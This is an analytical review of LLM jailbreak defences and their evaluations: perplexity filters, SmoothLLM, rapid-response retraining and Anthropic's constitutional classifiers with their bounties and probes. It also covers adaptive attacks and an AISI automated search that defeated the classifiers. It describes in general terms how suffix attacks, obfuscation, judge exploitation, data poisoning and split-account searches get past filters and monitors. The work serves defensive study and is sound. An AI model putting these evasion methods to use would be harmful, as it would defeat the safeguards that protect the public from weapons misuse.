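Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004. The perplexity is the fourth root of 1 ÷ 0.004, which is about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token is instead gibberish with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 32.

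Ordinary mistakes also raise perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the sentence "This film is good" had a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, which rose to 1,045 with an extra "d" at the end.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter two months after the suffix paper. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter let through every harmful request that had no suffix. It detected strange text and left the model to detect harm. They also tested a version that checks ten tokens at a time, which makes it harder to hide a short piece of gibberish in a long, fluent prompt.

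The basic filter caught every prompt with a suffix on four of the five models and 99% on the fifth, while the windowed version caught them all. But the basic filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one 8.9%. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, the windowed filter would flag nearly 900,000 of them. Jain and colleagues considered this untenable if the service rejected the flagged requests, and suggested passing them on to other defences.

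Jain and colleagues also attacked their own filter with a version of GCG that looked for suffixes with low perplexity. Without the filter, the most effective suffixes obtained harmful answers 52% of the time, but only 32% got past the windowed filter. The researchers concluded that the search programs of the time could not easily find suffixes that both had low perplexity and obtained harmful answers, partly because GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as many model evaluations as typical attacks on image classifiers. They left open whether filters would work better for text than they had for images, or whether someone would write a better search program.

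Later attacks supported the second possibility. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that a perplexity filter perfectly separated the original kind of suffix from natural prompts, but that an adaptive attack produced suffixes with much lower perplexity than the natural prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) also reports a successful adaptive attack on a perplexity filter protecting Llama-2-7B.

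Attackers don't necessarily need any of this, because a role-play template in fluent English has low perplexity from the start. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes perplexity filters as good at isolating attacks like GCG but less effective against others.

### Randomised smoothing

The suffixes were also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. They used this fragility in a defence based on randomised smoothing, which combines a model's outputs for several randomly altered copies of an input.

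SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each, say 10%. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then gives the user a randomly chosen answer from whichever group is larger.

If α is the chance that an altered copy gets a harmless answer, the defence works with probability

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

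where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, the defence works 80% of the time with one copy, 94% with five and 98% with nine. But when α is below one half, extra copies help the attacker. With α = 0.4, the figure falls from 40% with one copy to 32% with five and 27% with nine.

Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that a suffix stops working if at least k of its characters change, and otherwise still works. Take a prompt of 200 characters, half of which are the suffix. Changing 10% alters 20 characters, about ten of them in the suffix. If k is 5, the attack fails on nearly every altered copy and α is close to 1, but if k is 15, it fails on hardly any and α is close to 0. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that suffixes are fragile, which is reasonable for gibberish but doubtful for a readable template, because models can understand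 prose with typos.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of four automated attacks, two of them to near zero, and resisted adaptive versions of GCG. They describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as modest but not negligible. According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), however, changing individual characters gives only moderate protection against readable jailbreaks and can make ordinary requests unintelligible to the model. The paper proposes changes that keep the meaning instead. Most defences of that sort need a second language model, which, as *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* points out, may need protection as well.

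Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed, since the model must generate ten answers for ten copies. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes a related defence that deletes parts of the prompt and accepts it only if a filter judges every resulting version safe. Robey and colleagues objected that the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt, which makes the method impractical for most jailbreaks.

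### The 2025 re-test of published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 newer defences, which did not include perplexity filtering or SmoothLLM. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers blame the gap on the original tests, which typically reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose program such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

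Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. One adds a protective text to the prompt, and the adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. The other retrains the model on examples of attacks, and they succeeded against it 100% of the time. The other ten defences are against prompt injection. Four of those are filters. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The search program received each filter's confidence in its decision, which made the search easier than if it had received only whether the filter blocked the prompt.

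Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is between one program and the best efforts of a crowd, but it suggests that a defence can pass an automated test and still have weaknesses that people will find.

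Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers in this study plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The results are strong evidence against claims that these defences are robust, but little evidence of how many real attackers they would stop.

### The method and its successors in 2026

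GCG has become less effective against some newer models. Xu and colleagues ran it against five open models, separately for each of 100 harmful requests. It found a working suffix for 97% of the requests on Gemma-3-4B, but for only 28% on the later Gemma-4-E4B and for none on GPT-OSS-20B. They were comparing GCG with their own program and may have tuned GCG less carefully, so the decline could be smaller than it looks. Their program succeeded on 96% of the requests on GPT-OSS-20B, so that model resists GCG much better than it resists automated search in general.

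In the same August 2026 study, Xu and colleagues report that a single template built on two open models succeeded 44.1% of the time on average across six commercial models, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Success rates ranged from 17.2% on Grok-4.5 to 85.2% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Two months earlier, Willison had wondered on his blog whether Anthropic ever managed to deal with the kind of attack Zou and colleagues described in 2023. He thought the company's constitutional classifiers were relevant.

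## Retraining a filter from one example of a new jailbreak

A developer who expects attackers to get through eventually can try to shorten how long each jailbreak works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter can learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a single example. They did not rely on anyone building a perfect filter, because people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release.

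### From one example to a new filter

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer observes one or a few successful jailbreaks of a new kind.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind an example, then writes a variant that applies the same strategy to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak.
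3. The developer retrains the filter on the examples, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.
5. The developer tests the new filter on attacks of the same kind, on versions of the attack that it has not seen, and on harmless requests.

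Some of the variants are flawed. One was supposed to be about building a bomb but was instead about building a device that warns people in an emergency. Training on a variant like that teaches the filter to treat a harmless request as an attack.

### Results on the benchmark

Peng and colleagues used six kinds of jailbreak. Some are close to fixed templates, such as a claim that the model's rules have changed. Others rewrite every request, encode it, or lead up to it over several messages. The researchers attacked GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a version of Meta's LlamaGuard that checked only the input. They took three separate sets of 100 requests from AdvBench, one for the training examples, one for the main test and one for the unseen versions. AdvBench is so repetitive that the three sets probably share many subjects.

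They compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

| Method | How it works | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains LlamaGuard on the attacks and harmless requests | Largest reduction on both attack tests, and the smallest rise in refusals |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | More than a 15-fold reduction on attacks of the same kind, but much weaker on unseen versions |
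| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also lost much of its effect on unseen versions |
| Examples for the filter | Shows LlamaGuard the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Lost less of its effect on unseen versions |
| Protective text | Adds a text to the user's prompt before the model reads it | Sometimes did better on unseen versions than on the original kind |

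After retraining on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the filter reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on unseen versions. An attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time if it was of the same kind, and about 3% if it was an unseen version. The text patterns are a more flexible blocklist, so their weakness on unseen versions is evidence that retraining a filter is worth the extra work.

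Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the filter on the single examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both attack tests. With 1,000 variants per kind, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Using a better model to write the variants mattered less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, and not every intermediate upgrade helped.

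Anthropic, which partly funded the research, came to rely on it within a year. The company's safety policy requires it to fix jailbreaks promptly in models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, cites the research as an important part of the company's reason for believing it can fix them promptly.

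The benchmark doesn't establish whether rapid response would work on a real service. For it to work there, someone has to notice the attack, the example has to resemble what attackers try next, and the new filter has to be in place before serious harm occurs and not block too many ordinary users.

### Noticing the attack

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise harmful answers after users have received them, but not while the model is writing them. This is plausible because the developer can use a larger model or a human reviewer to check stored conversations. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline classifiers that can outperform the live ones because they don't have to run in real time.

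Suppose such a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful answer. An attacker who needs one answer has a 95% chance of going undetected, while one who needs 60 has only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But this assumes that the chance of catching each answer is independent of the others. If a template disguises the harm in a way that the monitor can't recognise, the monitor may miss all 60 answers.

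Attackers can also keep a jailbreak to themselves, as the Discord users of 2023 tried to do. Peng and colleagues reply that most people who find jailbreaks may be well-meaning and use much the same methods as malicious ones, so a developer can learn from the well-meaning group by paying for reports. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch forums and black markets. It thought an attacker was unlikely to find a good universal jailbreak well before everyone else did. It's hard to see how anyone could check that judgement, since the jailbreaks that matter are the ones nobody has reported. The defence has better prospects against a widely shared template, because someone will probably use it on trivial requests first, which gives the developer an example to retrain on.

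*AdaptiveGuard* tries to detect new jailbreaks automatically. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of familiar safe and unsafe prompts, flags the prompt if the distance is large, and retrains the filter on what it flags. In its test, it flagged 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure would be far lower on live traffic, where attacks are rare. If half the test prompts were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would wrongly flag roughly 300,000 of them, and nearly all the prompts used for retraining would be harmless.

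A developer can also look for new attacks itself, as OpenAI does for prompt injection. The company said in December that this problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it hoped to stay ahead through a "rapid response loop" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says its automated red teaming found a new class of attacks on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. It responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it. More recently, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses before wide release, and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. A developer that searches this way doesn't have to wait for a first victim, but it learns only about attacks that its own program can find.

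### From the example to its family

Some of the unseen versions in the benchmark closely resembled the originals. For one kind of jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, the unseen version just contained more examples. More importantly, attackers in the test could not search for jailbreaks that got past the retrained filter. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 re-test showed how much an adaptive attack can change the result, and a success rate of 3% is enough to give a search program a starting point. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the procedure may design attacks around it, and they call for more research.

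Anthropic has since run a more realistic test, using about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written against earlier classifiers. It split the prompts by date and trained on variants of the first half, which cut attack success on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Because people wrote these attacks and the split preserved their order, the result is good evidence that training on earlier attacks helps against later ones. Still, the red-teamers in the second half were trying to beat the old classifier, not the retrained one, and many may have been repeating what they had tried in the first half.

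Other work supports the narrower claim that a filter can learn a new kind of attack from very little data. *AdaptiveGuard* needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against each new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard, though the slowest case took 38. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), two detectors for a model that reads images and text at first failed completely on conversations that begin innocently and gradually turn harmful, but five to ten training examples greatly improved both.

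It is less clear whether learning one kind of jailbreak helps a filter catch a different kind. Anthropic says it can, and expects its system to become more robust as fixes accumulate. But Piet and colleagues' detector still missed most attacks from two unfamiliar search methods after months of weekly retraining. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the filters and attacks differ, but a developer shouldn't assume that training on one kind of jailbreak will protect against others.

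*DARWIN* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by continuously training a filter against an attack program that also keeps evolving. The resulting filter caught 95.0% of unsafe material on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison. Since those benchmarks are existing test sets, the figure doesn't show how the filter would perform against someone targeting it specifically.

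### How quickly the fix has to arrive

The number of harmful answers an attacker gets before the fix is roughly

answers before the fix = answers per day × (days until the developer notices + days until the new filter is live)

If a service takes a week to notice a new jailbreak and three more days to fix it, an attacker who gets one answer a day ends up with ten. An attacker who asks 60 questions on the first day gets all 60 answers before the fix.

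Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. Its plan allowed one to ten days for most fixes of this kind, and weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. Under its draft 2026 severity scale, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating when no fix is near.

Whether a response that takes days is fast enough depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious damage. They expect it to work better where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, or where people try a jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones. Anthropic relies on the same distinction. It assumes that someone without expert training trying to build a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected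 good, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Over a 60-day project, that would still leave six to twelve days with a working jailbreak. An attacker who saved up questions for those days might lose little, apart from the ability to ask about problems as they arose. Anthropic acknowledges a similar possibility, that someone could get a detailed plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. It considers sustained advice much more useful, but says it can't be confident about how likely the shorter route is. The argument for rapid response is therefore strongest for projects that need repeated troubleshooting, and weak for requests where one good answer is enough, such as a request for working malware.

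### The cost in false refusals

All five methods in the benchmark made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable. The increase was minimal for the retrained filter, but the test was easy. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after automated tools had removed inappropriate ones. Those tools probably removed many of the requests a filter is most likely to block by mistake, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The researchers also trained the filter on other WildChat requests, which they suggest partly explains why refusals barely rose. A developer could do the same with its own traffic, so this isn't necessarily an unfair advantage.

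Retraining raises the false positive rate more on harder questions. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on variants, the rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more refusal in every 28 questions. This mainly affects biologists, since most users never ask such questions. Anthropic thinks adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data can probably reduce the problem. Its retraining for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had a similar side effect on programmers.

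The side effects of retraining may be tolerable after one round but not after 20, and the 2024 benchmark doesn't test a long series of fixes. *AdaptiveGuard* tests repeated retraining by exposing the filter to successive waves of attacks. The filter's F1 score on familiar prompts varied by only 0.4% in either direction and ended at a median of 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were really unsafe, so it could hide a modest rise in false refusals.

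*Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can also slip misleading examples into the retraining data, which makes the new filter block chosen kinds of harmless requests or let certain jailbreaks through.

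## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that learn what to block from a written list of rules. Anthropic retrains them when it learns of a new jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in one area, that of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an amateur usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Anthropic later added classifiers against cyberattacks, including the ones used with Claude Fable 5.

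### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues call the list of rules a constitution. It defines kinds of content to block, such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of allowed content is essential for keeping false positives down because it gives the classifier harmless examples that are similar to the forbidden ones.

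A language model without safety training then writes example questions for every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. A program creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks, some of them templates. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests.

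The main advantage of this procedure is that the developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting real examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally improved with more training data, more styles of rewriting and a larger underlying model. But they warn that training on poor examples of attacks may make a classifier worse.

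### Stopping an answer partway through

The output classifier's task is harder than the input classifier's because a chatbot displays its answer while producing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Let zₜ be the classifier's raw score after token t, and let σ be the function that converts a raw score into a probability. The simplest prediction after token t is σ(zₜ). But the system can't take back a decision to stop, so in practice the highest probability so far determines whether it stops the answer. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.6 stops the answer at the second token, even though the third has a low probability.

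Training the classifier on the running maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one prediction to the other:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max σ(zₛ), with the maximum taken over all s ≤ t

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training.

The system can still stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of the attempts the user would have seen something harmful before the answer stopped.

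### The first bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated over two months. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An automated judge compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safety training. An answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average.

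Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000" hours. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made this the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed concerning gaps. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six questions, and their jailbreaks count as universal if "universal" means working on most requests.

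Sharma and colleagues reply that the best reports mostly exploited the judge. Some participants watered down the questions, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. When the researchers required answers as detailed as those from the model without safety training, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports combined. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the test measured weaknesses in both the judge and the classifiers.

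The choice of questions also mattered greatly. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. One report initially appeared to answer all ten questions, but the researchers then found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

To compare the layers, the researchers reran a tenth of the participants' prompts on differently protected models:

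| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone stopped very few of these attacks. Their success rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

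The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, so the bounty tested a filter that refused too many requests to be offered to customers.

### How much a partial jailbreak helps

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real project. They assume that every step of the project has to succeed, and that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of steps and a half-detailed one for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

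0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project of 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7% without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002% with them, a reduction of roughly 36,000-fold. The researchers' simulation gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold. For a project of ten steps, the chances are 60% and 7%, a reduction of only about eightfold.

In the model, an attacker gets one try at each step. A real attacker who notices that a step has failed can ask again, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that amateurs could probably recover from some errors this way. They present the calculation as an illustration. It explains why they care more about jailbreaks that work on every question than about ones that work on half, but the huge reduction depends on there being many steps and no retries.

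### A cheaper version

To make a version practical enough to use, the researchers wrote a longer list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single technique obtained answers to all ten test questions.

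The test set included thousands of prompts that used techniques absent from the data augmentation, so the result didn't depend only on recognising familiar techniques. But no one adjusted these attacks in response to this version's decisions. The researchers had also used their collection of jailbreaks when choosing the thresholds, which may make the classifiers look slightly more effective than they are.

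The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not a statistically significant increase. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A version built with the same improvements but the prototype's broader rules refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the classifiers' low refusal rate was partly due to their narrower rules.

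### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated judge told participants whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. It counted only people who passed the first level as participants, so presumably more people tried.

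Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It considered another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the jailbreak for some of the others. The remaining two did not meet its criteria. The company paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

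The four winners needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's later safeguards report. Even after getting answers to seven questions, they needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. This suggests their jailbreaks fell short of being fixed templates.

The jailbreaks' answers also contained less detail than those of a model without safety training. The passing answers averaged 4.8 points over the eight questions, while the unrestricted model's averaged 7.0, although the jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one question. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed, so the scores probably understate what the jailbreaks could have obtained.

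Anthropic points to two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week rather than practise finding and fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

A real attack might be easier in one important respect. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and the company acknowledges that they might be less robust. They were part of what Anthropic calls a three-part approach of making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that occur and repeatedly improving the defences.

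Five days is much longer than the few hours that Peng and colleagues reported for some earlier defences. Still, after the challenge Anthropic could no longer say, as it could after the bounty a month earlier, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It could say only that finding one took a skilled person about a week of full-time work.

### The next generation

Further tests revealed two broad classes of weakness in the first generation, which Anthropic calls reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Both benefited because the output classifier did not see the request. The attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, which means the jailbreak tax was 34% and 56% of the original accuracy. The researchers were more worried by the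 gap between the two attacks than reassured by the losses, because the gap suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three stages. The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then repeatedly checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This increased the computation needed to run the filter by 50%.

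To reduce computation, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything, its false positives use extra computing time but don't affect users. OpenAI's filters also have two tiers, but the first tier checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

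Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state at a given token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The model already calculates ψ, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier of 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

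A probe that checks every token can easily raise false alarms. One odd token could stop a harmless answer, so the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training. There is also a problem with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that shared beginning. The researchers instead gave each position a weight that grows with the probe's suspicion:

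wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ ÷ τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, the sum covers all the positions, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most suspicious ones. The probe can then rate the harmless beginning as harmless at little cost, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both scores:

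z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining a probe with a classifier works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its visible answer. The published comparison of probes and classifiers doesn't really test this claim, because it used a fixed set of about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, none designed to fool a probe.

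### Costs, refusals and red teaming

Human red-teamers attacked all four designs, trying to get answers to eight questions for rewards that eventually reached $35,000. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
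|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first generation worked on all eight questions, and participants said these took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The only high-risk jailbreak against the final system therefore worked on six or seven questions, and it took 30 hours to find.

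These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the first generation's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks, with a 21% chance of two or fewer. At the same rate, the expected number for the final system would be 3.7, with a 12% chance of one or none. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage system, there would be an almost 50% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and four of the questions partway through.

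The saving in computing power is much better established. The final system uses about a thirtieth of the computing power of the first generation, and Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs to run. Even if the final system is no more robust than the two-stage system, this saving makes it a substantial improvement.

Refusals have fallen less than Anthropic's reported 87% suggests. That percentage compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38%, which is the statistically insignificant increase measured on 5,000 conversations. The researchers' reimplementation of the first generation refused 0.073% of traffic, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

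### Human testers and search programs

Surviving 1,736 hours of red teaming is good evidence that most people won't break a filter within a few hours. It is weaker evidence about programs, which can make far more attempts. If one in a million attempts like these testers' would produce a universal jailbreak, there would be an 82% chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. A program that made five million attempts of the same quality would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

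A real search builds on its best results rather than making independent attempts, so it should be faster than the calculation implies. But it can also get stuck where a person would try something completely different. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the human participants together did better than the search program.

"Human" red teaming isn't purely manual either. Testers of the final system made nearly two attempts a minute, which is fast for someone writing each prompt carefully, so some probably used scripts. Sharma and colleagues mention that participants in the first bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks.

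A footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the most direct comparison. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. It isn't clear whether they succeeded because of their expertise or their tools.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. A filter that has withstood thousands of hours of human testing may therefore still fail against a good automated search.

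How much this matters depends on who can run such a search. AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details and did not release its code or the jailbreaks. It also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer attempts. In a 2026 review of its safety policy, Anthropic similarly describes the standard behind the classifiers as mainly concerned with people of "relatively modest resources and expertise".

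That distinction holds only while skilled attackers keep their results private. If one of them publishes a template, any amateur can use it to get the same access, at least until the developer blocks it.

### Watching for repeated blocked attempts

AISI thinks it may be very difficult to stop this kind of search just by improving the classifiers. It recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a filter that checks each one separately can't detect a search in progress. Anthropic suggested something similar after its 2025 challenge, saying it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

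Blocked requests are a useful sign of an attack because harmless users rarely have many requests blocked. If someone sends 100 harmless requests a day to a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter will block one about every 20 days. If the errors are independent, it will block three or more on the same day only about once in 50,000 days. An automated search for a jailbreak may trigger hundreds of blocks in a short time.

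The errors won't be independent for every user. A toxicologist who asks about the same dangerous compounds all week may be blocked repeatedly, so banning accounts automatically would drive away some legitimate scientists. Anthropic exempts certain users from the classifiers after checking their organisations and security practices, which reduces the problem but gives attackers a reason to steal those accounts. An attacker could also split a search among several accounts, which the developer would then have to link.

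AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. The result therefore shows a weakness in the classifiers, but not that an ordinary customer could have completed the search unnoticed. AISI told both companies before publishing. Both have since developed measures against this particular method and are still testing their defences with AISI. AISI gives no details of the measures, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

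Anthropic has since added another kind of monitoring, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Like the probe, this takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the text. The system has been running since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It flags conversations for review but doesn't block them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

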